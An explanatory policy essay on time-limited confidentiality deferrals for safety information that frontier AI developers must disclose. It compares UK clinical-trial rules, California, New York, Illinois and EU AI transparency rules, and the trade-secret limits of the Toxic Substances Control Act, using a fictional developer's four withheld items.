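# Time-limited confidentiality deferrals for AI safety information that developers must disclose

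## What a confidentiality deferral is

A confidentiality deferral is permission to publish legally required information later than the normal deadline, by a date fixed in advance. Regulators use deferrals where early publication would give a firm's competitors that information. In the United Kingdom, for example, a drug company can hold back the results of an early clinical trial for some years while it develops the drug, but it must still publish them.

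Confidentiality deferrals are relevant to artificial intelligence because some jurisdictions now require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish safety documents. The main ones are the safety framework, which contains a developer's rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its models, and the model report (or system card), which covers one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Parts of these documents can be useful to a rival, so the California and New York laws exempt trade secrets from publication. Under a deferral, the developer would withhold such a part temporarily and then have to publish it.

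### The four parts

A deferral consists of a duty to publish, a reason for delay, a release date, and a consequence for missing that date. The British rules for clinical trials provide an example. Since 28 April 2026, the sponsor of a drug trial (the company or institution responsible for it) has had to publish a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end, according to the Health Research Authority's *Publication and dissemination of research findings*. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which handles deferral requests, normally agrees to one only where delay is necessary to protect commercially confidential information. A sponsor with any other reason needs a strong justification.

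The release date falls up to 30 months after the end of the trial. In the HRA's example, a trial ends on 1 June 2027 and the sponsor must publish by 1 December 2029. If the sponsor then moves the end of the trial to 1 January 2028, the release date moves to 1 July 2030. So a date "fixed in advance" may be a fixed interval counted from an event that the firm partly controls. While the sponsor waits, it should keep a minimal entry on a public registry, with the sponsor's name, the nature of the trial, its dates and the justification for the deferral. Such an entry is an interim record, which lets outsiders see that something is missing, why, and ideally until when.

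The consequence is the least developed of the four parts. The HRA's guidance on deferrals lists what a sponsor must complete before the period ends but attaches no penalty to failure. Any sanction has to come from elsewhere in the law, such as regulation 17(2)(b) of the Clinical Trials Regulations, which lets the licensing authority take outstanding failures into account. A recent American case had the same gap, though it concerned government review of AI models rather than publication. An executive order allows "up to thirty days" for the review. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, when the government applied the order to the model GPT-5.6, nobody had defined when the period began, what justified an extension or what happened when the period ended. The article proposes that the developer may release the model by default if the period expires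 and the government has invoked no other legal authority.

### A fictional developer and four items

Suppose that a frontier developer releases a new model on 1 March 2027. Its model report is due the same day, and the law requires the report to cover everything below. The developer wants to hold back four items:

- (a) the model's score on a test of how much it helps people with biological weapons;
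- (b) the prompting and fine-tuning method that drew out that score, that is, how the testers worded their requests and what further training they gave the model before testing it;
- (c) the design of the classifier that blocks misuse, a separate program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content;
- (d) the training compute, the total amount of computation that went into training the model.

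Items (a) and (b) are hard to separate. A model that does badly when testers ask it plain questions may do much better after they fine-tune it for the task, so a reader who sees a low score without the method cannot tell whether the model is weak or the test was inadequate. Item (d) is a single number, but a rival could use it to estimate how much the developer spent and how efficiently it trains.

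### Other ways of withholding

The developer could keep these items from its competitors without any deferral. The alternatives differ in who gets to read an item, and when.

Redaction removes passages from a published document, with no date for restoring them unless the rule sets one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a transparency framework for the industry under which a company could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. The company would have to identify each redaction briefly and justify it.

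A full exemption removes the duty to disclose. British clinical trial rules allow both exemptions and deferrals, but on different grounds. According to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, a sponsor may obtain an exemption in exceptional circumstances such as national defence or security, but can only request a deferral to protect a commercial interest. This division makes sense if commercial sensitivity fades over a few years and a security risk may not.

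Regulator-only disclosure gives the full information to an authority that keeps it confidential. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, 2024) describes a growing consensus among experts that developers should report safety information to trusted actors in government and industry. New York's draft AI bill of 2025 had a weak version of this. The attorney general or the state's Division of Homeland Security could ask for the unredacted safety framework, but *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) points out that nothing obliged them to ask. Outside researchers learn nothing from regulator-only disclosure, but it combines easily with a deferral, since the authority can hold the full text while the public waits for it.

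Finally, a firm may delay publishing something that nobody required it to publish. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind set the embargo itself and can lengthen it, or never publish a paper, without breaking any law. The embargo is therefore not a confidentiality deferral, though it too has a waiting period and a commercial reason.

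For the fictional developer's training compute, item (d), the arrangements would work out as follows.

| Arrangement | On 1 March 2027 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | An interim record shows that the developer is holding the figure back, why, and until when | The developer must publish the figure by the release date |
| Redaction | The model report has a gap where the figure belongs, perhaps with a justification | The gap stays unless the rule sets a date for filling it |
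| Full exemption | The developer owes the public no figure | No duty arises later |
| Regulator-only disclosure | The authority has the figure and the public does not | The authority goes on keeping it confidential |
| Voluntary embargo (if no law required the figure) | The developer delays the figure by its own choice | The developer publishes if it still wants to |

### Trade secrets and commercially confidential information

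Most claims to withhold commercial information rest on one of two concepts, the narrower of which is the trade secret. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets much the same test, requiring that the information be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret.

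Some laws define commercially confidential information more broadly than trade secrets. For the HRA it means any information that is not publicly available and whose disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest of the sponsor". This definition does not require that anyone took steps to keep the information secret, or that its value comes from secrecy. The difference matters for item (a). Suppose that the model scored alarmingly high and that customers would leave if they knew. This harm fits badly with the idea of a trade secret, because it would come from customers reading the score, not from a rival using it. It fits the HRA's wording much better, and the dispute would then be about whether an interest in customers not knowing is "legitimate".

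Even the narrower concept covers a lot. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, calls the American definition "very broad". Hattingh writes that inside an AI company it could cover architecture, training data, system prompts, compute, research ideas and even knowledge of what does not work. The fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could itself be a trade secret. Testing procedures could qualify too. He imagines a developer redacting a whole procedure because a competitor could rebuild its new and very efficient test from the basic premise alone. All four of the fictional developer's items are on this list or close to it. Companies in other industries have already claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workplace diversity figures.

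The requirement of reasonable secrecy measures excludes little information, because frontier developers routinely guard nearly everything. For example, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is suing over a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data and has no exception for trade secrets. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI's lawyers claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and the methods of cleaning them. As evidence of secrecy, they cited confidentiality terms that every employee signs and that cover all parts of the development process. They argued that a competitor who knew how much data xAI had could work out what it lacked itself. A developer could make nearly the same argument about training compute.

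That argument has not gone well so far. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but a company has to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that the appeal judges also appeared sceptical at a hearing on 18 November 2026.

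Many such disputes probably depend on the level of detail. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that a firm can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" than for a general description, because a competitor can copy the nuts and bolts directly. On that reasoning, the full recipe in item (b) is a stronger trade secret than a statement that the testers fine-tuned the model. But a court usually decides whether something is a trade secret only if somebody sues. Until then the firm has an incentive to treat a doubtful secret as a real one, so if a rule relies on the firm's word, many of the secrets claimed under it will be doubtful.

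### The bargain and its weak point

A trade secret ceases to exist once the public knows it, so a deferral gives the firm a say in when the secret ends but cannot preserve it. The firm keeps its lead for a time, ideally while the lead is worth most, and the public eventually gets all the information, which redaction does not guarantee. If the fictional developer obtained a twelve-month deferral for item (b), outside researchers could check its biological-weapons testing from 1 March 2028. For the year before that, people would be using the model while nobody outside the developer could make that check.

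The downside of delaying disclosure may be tolerable for AI. *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a delay reduces the burden on a company because it has longer to work out what to disclose and is less likely to reveal something about a future release. The post considers a delay of a few months probably acceptable unless AI progress has sped up massively. This is a judgement about how quickly the information becomes outdated for the public, and it is not based on measurements.

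A developer gives up nothing when it applies for a deferral and promises to publish later, but on the release date it must give up whatever lead remains. If the method in item (b) is still ahead of its rivals' methods, the developer gains by withholding it, just as it did before. The incentive may even grow. In *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warned that more capable models may bring in more revenue, so a company loses more if transparency duties delay its next release. CDT cited a report that Google had broken a 2023 commitment to publish reports on all significant new public models. That commitment was voluntary, so the case is evidence of the temptation to withhold, but not of how a firm behaves under a legal duty.

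The authority may not insist on publication either, since it has already accepted once that publication would harm the firm, and the firm can make the same argument again. British practice for phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people, is lenient in this way. When the volunteers are healthy, a sponsor can withhold the results for 90 months after the trial ends and then request another 30. HRA's *Deferrals in Phase 1 trials* states that the authority will normally grant a request made on commercial grounds unless there are exceptional circumstances. The two periods add up to ten years, the longest deferral the HRA allows, and this cap does more to get the results published than any review of the sponsor's reasons.

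An American authority would also have to consider the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation, because trade secrets can count as property. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which Hattingh recounts, the Environmental Protection Agency had received pesticide data under assurances of secrecy, and the Supreme Court held that the agency could not go back on them. The same disclosure rule was lawful for data that Monsanto submitted later without such assurances. A deferral with a fixed release date should be safer legally, since the firm knew when it applied that secrecy would end. But in 2002 a lower court found that tobacco companies had a reasonable expectation of secrecy without any explicit promise, because the law had long let them keep their ingredients secret. An authority that grants every extension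 could create a similar expectation.

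## What frontier AI developers must publish and may withhold today

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have publication rules for frontier AI developers that let them withhold some commercially sensitive text. The rules allow redaction and, in the EU, disclosure only to regulators, but none sets a date on which the developer must release what it withheld.

### What the rules require

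The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) came first, and the governor signed it on 29 September 2025. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a report on the model no later than the day it makes the model available to third parties. Every report must include basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

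The large developer must also publish its safety framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats California's publication duties and redaction clause almost word for word. One difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas a Californian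 one must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Illinois General Assembly passed as SB 315, uses the same template and requires developers to publish a framework from 1 January 2028. It also requires them to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format and to hire an independent auditor every year.

In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code commits signatories to giving their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models. Signatories must publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the Code's term for large-scale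 risks specific to the most capable models. They need not publish a summary of the report on a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers must publish | Safety framework; model report with summaries of risk assessments and results | The same, with a detailed framework | The same as California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the yearly audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary for systemic risk |
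| By when | Model report by deployment; changes to the framework within 30 days | The same, from 1 January 2027 | The same, with frameworks from 1 January 2028; audit report within 30 days of receipt | No deadline for the public summaries |
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | The same | Keeping safety and security measures effective; protecting sensitive commercial information |
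| What the developer must say about a redaction | Its character and justification, as far as the reason for it permits | The same | The same | No stated duty |
| Who sees the full text | No authority has a stated right to it | No authority has a stated right to it, but the oversight office may add reporting duties | The auditor; the state gets the audit report with redactions | The AI Office, except where national security law requires redactions |
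| How long the developer must keep the full text | Five years | Five years | Five years; the full audit report for as long as the model is in deployment, plus five years | Ten years from market launch for detailed technical documentation |
| Release date for withheld text | None | None | None | None |

### How redaction works in the three states

In all three states the developer decides what to redact, without seeking approval from any authority or notifying one. The redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the interests in the table. Trade secrets are the only commercial interest listed, so it would be hard to justify redacting an alarming test score on the grounds that it might drive customers away. The European phrase "sensitive commercial information" is looser and would give the developer a better chance of redacting the score.

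The published version must describe each redaction's character and justification. A reader therefore learns roughly what is missing and why, as with the interim record of a British clinical trial, but not how long it will be withheld. The developer can also limit the description, which is required only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It could argue, for instance, that naming the type of safeguard it had redacted would help an attacker. This is sometimes true for a security secret but harder to believe for a trade secret, since disclosing that "we have removed the number of training operations" would not help a competitor.

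The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a second limit on redaction. A developer that redacted a bad test result but left a reassuring sentence next to it would probably violate the ban. But the ban exempts statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith, and someone would first have to find out what the developer had redacted.

Redactions are difficult to check in California. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months. But the California Legislature gave neither this office nor the Attorney General an explicit right to see the unredacted versions of published documents. The Attorney General can sue over a document that does not comply with the law, but would presumably first need some reason to suspect the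 redaction.

New York's 2025 bill would have let state officials ask for the unredacted framework, but the amended act does not. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the bill also required the developer to keep the unredacted copy for as long as the model remained in deployment, plus five years. The amended act requires only five years. The earlier version, the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also let developers redact to protect the privacy of employees or customers, while the amended act allows this only where another law requires it. The state can still make rules through a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks.

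Of the three states, only Illinois guarantees that an outsider will read the redacted passages. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything published under the act, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes or copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and reports. That section contains the redaction clause, so an auditor could in principle find that a passage redacted as a trade secret did not need to be.

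An audit report containing such a finding goes to the developer, which publishes it with redactions and sends the same redacted copy to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the Illinois General Assembly entitles them to a version "with redactions". The developer could not lawfully redact a criticism merely because it was embarrassing, but the developer again decides which redactions are necessary. It also chooses and pays the auditor, whose independence rests on a ban on financial interests between the two companies and a rule that payment may not depend on the result.

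### Withheld text has no release date

The state laws set no date for releasing redacted text. The closest provision requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, which ensures that it still exists if a court or a later legislature wants it. After that, developers may delete the text without publishing it. If a deferral were added to these laws, developers would have to keep the text until the release date. Five years would be long enough for a deferral of one or two years, but not for one close to the ten years that British rules allow for some early drug trials.

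The redaction clauses do not require a developer to restore redacted text once it no longer needs protection. They allow only "necessary" redactions, but they apply "when" a developer publishes a document, so text can stay redacted after the secret in it has become public or worthless. This is a smaller problem for safety frameworks, because a developer must review its framework every year and must be able to justify the redactions afresh each time it publishes a modified version. A model report normally appears once, when the model comes out, so its redactions can stay for good, even after the developer has withdrawn the model.

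Information that developers file confidentially with the states does not become public later either. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois exempted reports of safety incidents and of risks from internal use from their public records laws, without an end date. The public will instead get an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, 1 January 2028 in New York and 1 January 2029 in Illinois.

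California would probably need a new statute to set a release date for redacted information. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules on which federal incident-reporting standards count as equivalent, and directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates to definitions. Neither power covers redactions. Cities and counties cannot set a date either, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In New York, the oversight office could try to set a date using its power to add publication requirements. A developer would object that the act entitles developers to redact trade secrets. The office could answer that it was only requiring developers to check, after a fixed time, whether a redaction was still necessary.

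Congress could change disclosure rules in every state at once, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Tech Policy Press describes two federal bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. The article does not mention a release date for withheld information under either bill, but its descriptions are too brief to rule one out.

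### Short delays that are not deferrals

The European Code allows a delay that resembles a deferral. A signatory normally has to give the AI Office its model report by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately hands over an interim report. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape.

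So there is a duty, a limit on the delay and something resembling an interim record. But the delay is meant to let the company launch its model while it finishes the paperwork, and the report then goes to a regulator, which leaves the public no better informed. The other short periods in the table and in the Code also give developers time to prepare documents. A Californian developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework, and a European signatory has five business days to send an updated report to the AI Office.

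A true deferral would be hard to create under the current Code because its public summaries have no deadline to extend. The European Commission would first have to say when a summary is due and what it must contain. Otherwise, a company that wanted to wait could publish late or publish less.

Another rule in the Code comes closer to a deferral. Signatories must give independent researchers access to their most capable models for testing after release, and may not retaliate against researchers who meet certain conditions. One condition is that the researchers follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

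This rule limits how long a company can keep somebody else's findings from the public. The researchers have no legal duty to publish, so the rule does not defer a required disclosure. Still, it shows that an AI code can set a specific time limit on secrecy. The code also allows longer delays, and its only example of a reason is safety. A company would have a weak case for delaying publication beyond 30 days because the results were commercially damaging.

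### What the fictional developer would have to publish

The law that applies to the fictional developer requires its model report to cover all four items it wants to withhold. The actual laws are much less demanding. If the developer is large enough, the California and New York laws both apply when it releases its model on 1 March 2027, and under either it could probably leave out most of this material without redacting anything.

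- (a) The biological weapons score falls under the results of risk assessments, but the law requires only a summary of these. A sentence stating that the model stayed below the developer's threshold for biological risk might be enough.
- (b) The prompting and fine-tuning method is part of how the developer carried out the assessment. Again a summary is due, and the laws do not fix how detailed it must be.
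- (c) The developer has to describe how it applies safeguards in general. It does not have to explain how its misuse classifier works.
- (d) Training compute is not on the list at all. Rivals can infer only that the model used more than 10²⁶ operations, since otherwise the law would not apply to it.

In Europe, the AI Office would receive nearly all of this information. A full model report contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, an explanation of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of every safety mitigation and its limitations. It also includes a high-level description of the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The exception is total training compute, which the Code does not list among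 the report's contents.

The AI Office's ability to use so much material depends on its staff. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, and warned that nobody at the office had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

Adding a deferral clause to the current state laws would therefore have little effect. A developer has no reason to apply to delay publishing a number until 2028 if it can satisfy the law in 2027 with a sentence that omits the number. Legislatures would first have to require developers to publish specific items. The European Code is a better starting point because a regulator holds the complete text from the beginning, but it lacks a duty to publish the removed passages and a date for doing so.

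### Voluntary commitments and company practice

Developers promised transparency before any of these laws existed. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading companies agreed to tell the public how they manage severe risks, except where disclosure would increase risk or would divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They agreed to share the details they could not publish with trusted actors, such as their home governments. The commitments don't set a date for releasing withheld information either, but they do contain a balancing test that the state laws lack. Under SB 53, developers may redact a trade secret however much the public would gain from reading it.

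Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) would let developers redact more than the state laws do. Its grounds for redaction include confidential business information, which might cover the alarming test score. In other respects it anticipated the legislation: developers would publish a framework, publish a system card at deployment, and keep copies of the framework for five years. It also proposed a 30-day right to cure, so a company that had redacted too much could presumably avoid a penalty by restoring the passage within that time. The proposal has no provision for later restoring text that was properly redacted.

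None of these laws and promises requires anyone to count redactions, so it is hard to tell how often developers redact information. Californian developers do not have to register their redactions, and the state's required annual reports cover safety incidents and reports from employees, not withheld text. New York's oversight office could include figures in its annual report, which may cover anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, but it does not have to. An outsider who wanted a count would have to look for the marked gaps in every framework and model report.

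Even a careful count of redactions would understate how much developers withhold. The laws require summaries, so a developer can hide information by writing a vaguer summary instead of redacting part of a precise one. The developer does not have to justify the vagueness, and readers cannot see that anything is missing. A detailed report with ten redactions may well tell the public more than a thin report with none, so regulators who penalised redactions by number would encourage thin reports.

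### The federal government's own secrecy

The US federal government has become more secretive about its own assessments of frontier models. The June 2026 executive order on pre-release reviews directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write the review framework. Tech Policy Press reports that the White House now intends to keep that framework secret. Days after the president signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that assesses models, to stop publishing reports of its results.

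The article accepts that some technical details should be classified but objects to keeping the whole process secret. It cites export controls, for which the government has for decades published the thresholds that bring a product under the rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It proposes that the government publish at least the number of frontier AI models reviewed, how long the reviews took and their outcomes.

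The federal reviews are voluntary, and a developer can advertise that its model completed one. Customers have no published standard to compare that claim with, and they have to rely on the developer's own summary of the test results.

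## Deciding which safety information may be deferred

A legislature that requires developers to publish specific items must also decide which items they may publish late. It can settle most cases by asking three questions in order. These questions cover only commercial reasons for delay. Information that would help someone cause harm, such as a way to bypass a safeguard, needs separate treatment.

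### Three questions

1. Does anyone need the item now to avoid or judge a serious risk? If so, the developer publishes it by the normal deadline, whatever the commercial cost.
2. Would publication harm the firm commercially, and by what route? Unless a rival could use the item against the firm, the developer publishes it by the normal deadline.
3. Does that harm fade with time? If it does, the developer may defer the item. If it does not, the developer gives the item to the regulator only, and the regulator checks periodically whether the claim still holds.

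The authority considers the public's need for the information before the commercial harm, because a firm can describe some commercial harm from almost any disclosure. If it started with the harm, it would be weighing the firm's documented loss against a public benefit that nobody had argued for.

The authority should decide which passages of a document may be deferred, rather than deferring whole documents. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US federal statute on industrial chemicals, takes this approach. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, confidential information stays protected when a firm mixes it with information that is open to the public, but the firm cannot use this to hide the rest of the document. *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on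 such claims, also requires the firm to supply a public copy, and the agency may reject one that is blank or much shorter than the original.

In the first question, "serious risk" could mean the same as catastrophic risk in the state AI laws, although a legislature might want a lower threshold than the 50 casualties in those laws. "Need" is harder to define. One test is whether a competent outsider would judge the risk differently after reading the item. The EPA applied a similar test when companies asked it to treat more kinds of information as separate from a chemical safety study. It refused for any kind of information that readers might need to interpret the study.

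Sometimes only a few people need the item. TSCA lets a treating doctor or nurse obtain confidential information about a chemical by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, first responders and poison control centres can get the information first and sign afterwards. The AI equivalent might be another developer whose model has the same flaw, who could receive the item immediately. The authority would then ask the second question about everyone else.

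The second question depends on how disclosure would lose a firm money, because only some kinds of loss deserve protection. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, examined what developers could disclose before they start training a model. He notes that competitors who knew the training dates might change their own release plans. Rivals would gain from knowing those dates or the training compute. He also reports an allegation that companies keep quiet about training data because disclosure could expose scraped copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. The possible losses from such a lawsuit, however large, do not justify hiding the evidence, and neither does the loss of customers alarmed by a test score. The test for deferral is therefore narrower than the British definition of commercially confidential information.

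A firm should also have to show that the harm is likely. The EPA requires companies to explain, separately for each type of information, why substantial competitive harm is probable rather than just possible. They must also state that they have a reasonable basis to believe that nobody can readily discover the information by reverse engineering.

As for the third question, some secrets lose their value at a known event. Training dates, for example, are of little use to a rival once the model is on sale. A training method loses its value more gradually, as other developers find equally good ones. Other information, such as the terms on which a supplier sells data, may stay sensitive indefinitely. TSCA makes a similar distinction, since most confidentiality claims lapse after ten years unless the firm renews them, but claims for manufacturing processes and customer names have no end date. Information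 that stays sensitive is better disclosed only to the regulator, because if the authority deferred its publication, it would have to either extend the deferral repeatedly or publish the secret for little public benefit.

### Health and safety studies under TSCA

Legislatures can list in advance the information that no firm may withhold for commercial reasons. Section 14(b) of the U.S. Toxic Substances Control Act does this for health and safety studies. It removes commercial protection from any such study that a firm submits under the act, and from the data the EPA obtains from it, if the chemical is already on the market or the act requires testing or advance notice for it.

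The section has two exceptions. It does not authorise the EPA to release information that would reveal how a company makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. The public can therefore learn how a product affects people without learning how to make it. A similar rule for AI would let the public learn about a model's dangerous capabilities, but not the architecture and training process that produced them.

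Section 14(b) lifts the ban on disclosure but does not itself require the EPA to publish anything. If someone requests the study under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency may not refuse on grounds of commercial confidentiality. If an AI law copied only this section, the public would depend on someone knowing what to request, so the law would also need a duty to publish.

Much also depends on what counts as part of a study. The act includes all "underlying information". The EPA's 2023 rule nevertheless excludes four kinds of detail:

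- the identity of the company that submits the study, and of its laboratory if the two are closely linked;
- internal code names for the product;
- the names of laboratory staff, and the names and private details of the people studied;
- product development and marketing plans, costs and other financial data.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argued in court that this made the definition of a study too narrow. The court upheld the definition, according to Justia's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2024). The exclusions seem harmless for AI too, since readers rarely need a tester's name or a model's code name to interpret a result. But readers will want the testing organisation's name, so they can tell whether the developer tested its own model.

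TSCA also has a general override for information outside these studies. The EPA must disclose confidential information when this is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider costs in deciding. If the agency bans a chemical, it presumes that information about the chemical is no longer protected as confidential, though a manufacturer can ask for continued secrecy or a delay. The list of protected studies gives firms certainty in ordinary cases, while the override covers cases that Congress did not foresee.

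### State laws that limit trade secrecy

Hattingh cites two state laws to show that states can already limit trade secrecy for the sake of public safety. The first is California's law on fracking and similar ways of stimulating oil and gas wells. As amended by the California Legislature's *SB463* (2019), it has a list of information that can never be a trade secret:

- the identities of the chemicals in each additive;
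- the concentrations of the additives in the fluid;
- air and other pollution monitoring data;
- health and safety data about the fluids;
- the composition of the fluid that flows back out of the well.

A supplier that claims a trade secret about a chemical ingredient must still give the state the full information, and must give the public a list of the additive's ingredients, in any order, in place of the withheld details. This lets residents find out which chemicals a company is pumping underground without giving competitors the complete recipe.

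Hattingh's second example is a Pennsylvania storage tank regulation that lets the state require disclosure of information about public health, safety, welfare or the environment, even if it is a trade secret. The state's waste regulations have a similar limit in *25 PA Code § 287.5*, which requires a company that wants confidentiality to show that the information is commercially confidential and unrelated to any of those four subjects.

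He also points to a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress that would apply the same idea to AI. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for certain errors that their products make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its model card and specification, and could redact only trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product. This bargain would also reduce the risk that the disclosure requirement would unconstitutionally take trade secrets without compensation, since a developer that wanted to keep everything secret could forgo the protection.

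The Pennsylvania and federal wording would be too broad for a frontier model report. Nearly everything in such a report relates to safety, including the training compute and the exact wording of test questions, so a developer could withhold almost nothing. California's list is more precise, but the legislature had to know in advance which facts mattered. That was easier for fracking fluids than it would be for AI evaluations, whose methods are still changing.

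### Hattingh's public-interest exception

Hattingh proposes a necessity test, under which a developer could not redact a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's procedures for managing them. The developer could still redact it for another reason, such as public safety, and could redact trade secrets that were less important to the public. He would let the legislature add specific rules to this test, for example that model weights are always exempt, or that developers must describe their safety tests in enough detail for readers to assess them.

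He argues that the burden on developers would be small. Unless the state contested a redaction, the exception would apply only when the developer concluded that readers needed a trade secret, that it had no other way to inform them, and that it had no other ground for redaction. He also wants the attorney general to be able to challenge redactions, but considers the exception more important. With the exception in place, developers would know from the start that a trade secret is not always protected, so it would be harder for them to claim later that they had expected permanent secrecy.

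One objection is that a developer would not know exactly what "necessary" and "reasonably inform" meant until the state or a court ruled on a redaction. Hattingh accepts that nobody can say in advance exactly which information will be critical enough, and regards the resulting room for disagreement as an advantage. A developer that has just built an expensive new test may see it differently, and could protect itself by writing a vaguer report, since the proposal would leave developers considerable freedom over what to include and how to frame it.

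The chemical industry and its critics have had a similar dispute. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law organisation, objected that an industry white paper had replaced TSCA's plain rule on health and safety studies with a test that balanced competing interests. The industry favoured balancing because the plain rule favoured disclosure. The state AI laws have the opposite default, so balancing would help the public. But the critics preferred a plain rule because a company with good lawyers can argue about a balance for a long time, and that reason still applies.

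The second objection is that the exception would discourage investment in testing. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that criticises the EPA's practice of publishing full study reports, writes that companies spend millions of dollars on health and safety studies and need assurance that their data will be protected. The problem could be worse in AI, because the more a new test reveals about a model's dangers, the more likely it is that the public needs to know how the test works. The developers with the best tests would therefore lose the most. A developer might then use an older public test instead of creating a new one.

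This objection has some force, but a developer must assess catastrophic risk whether or not it can keep its methods secret, just as the EPA can require chemical companies to test their products. A frontier developer earns its money from models, so it may lose little if a rival copies one of its safety tests. It loses more if the technique also makes models more capable, as the fine-tuning in item (b) might.

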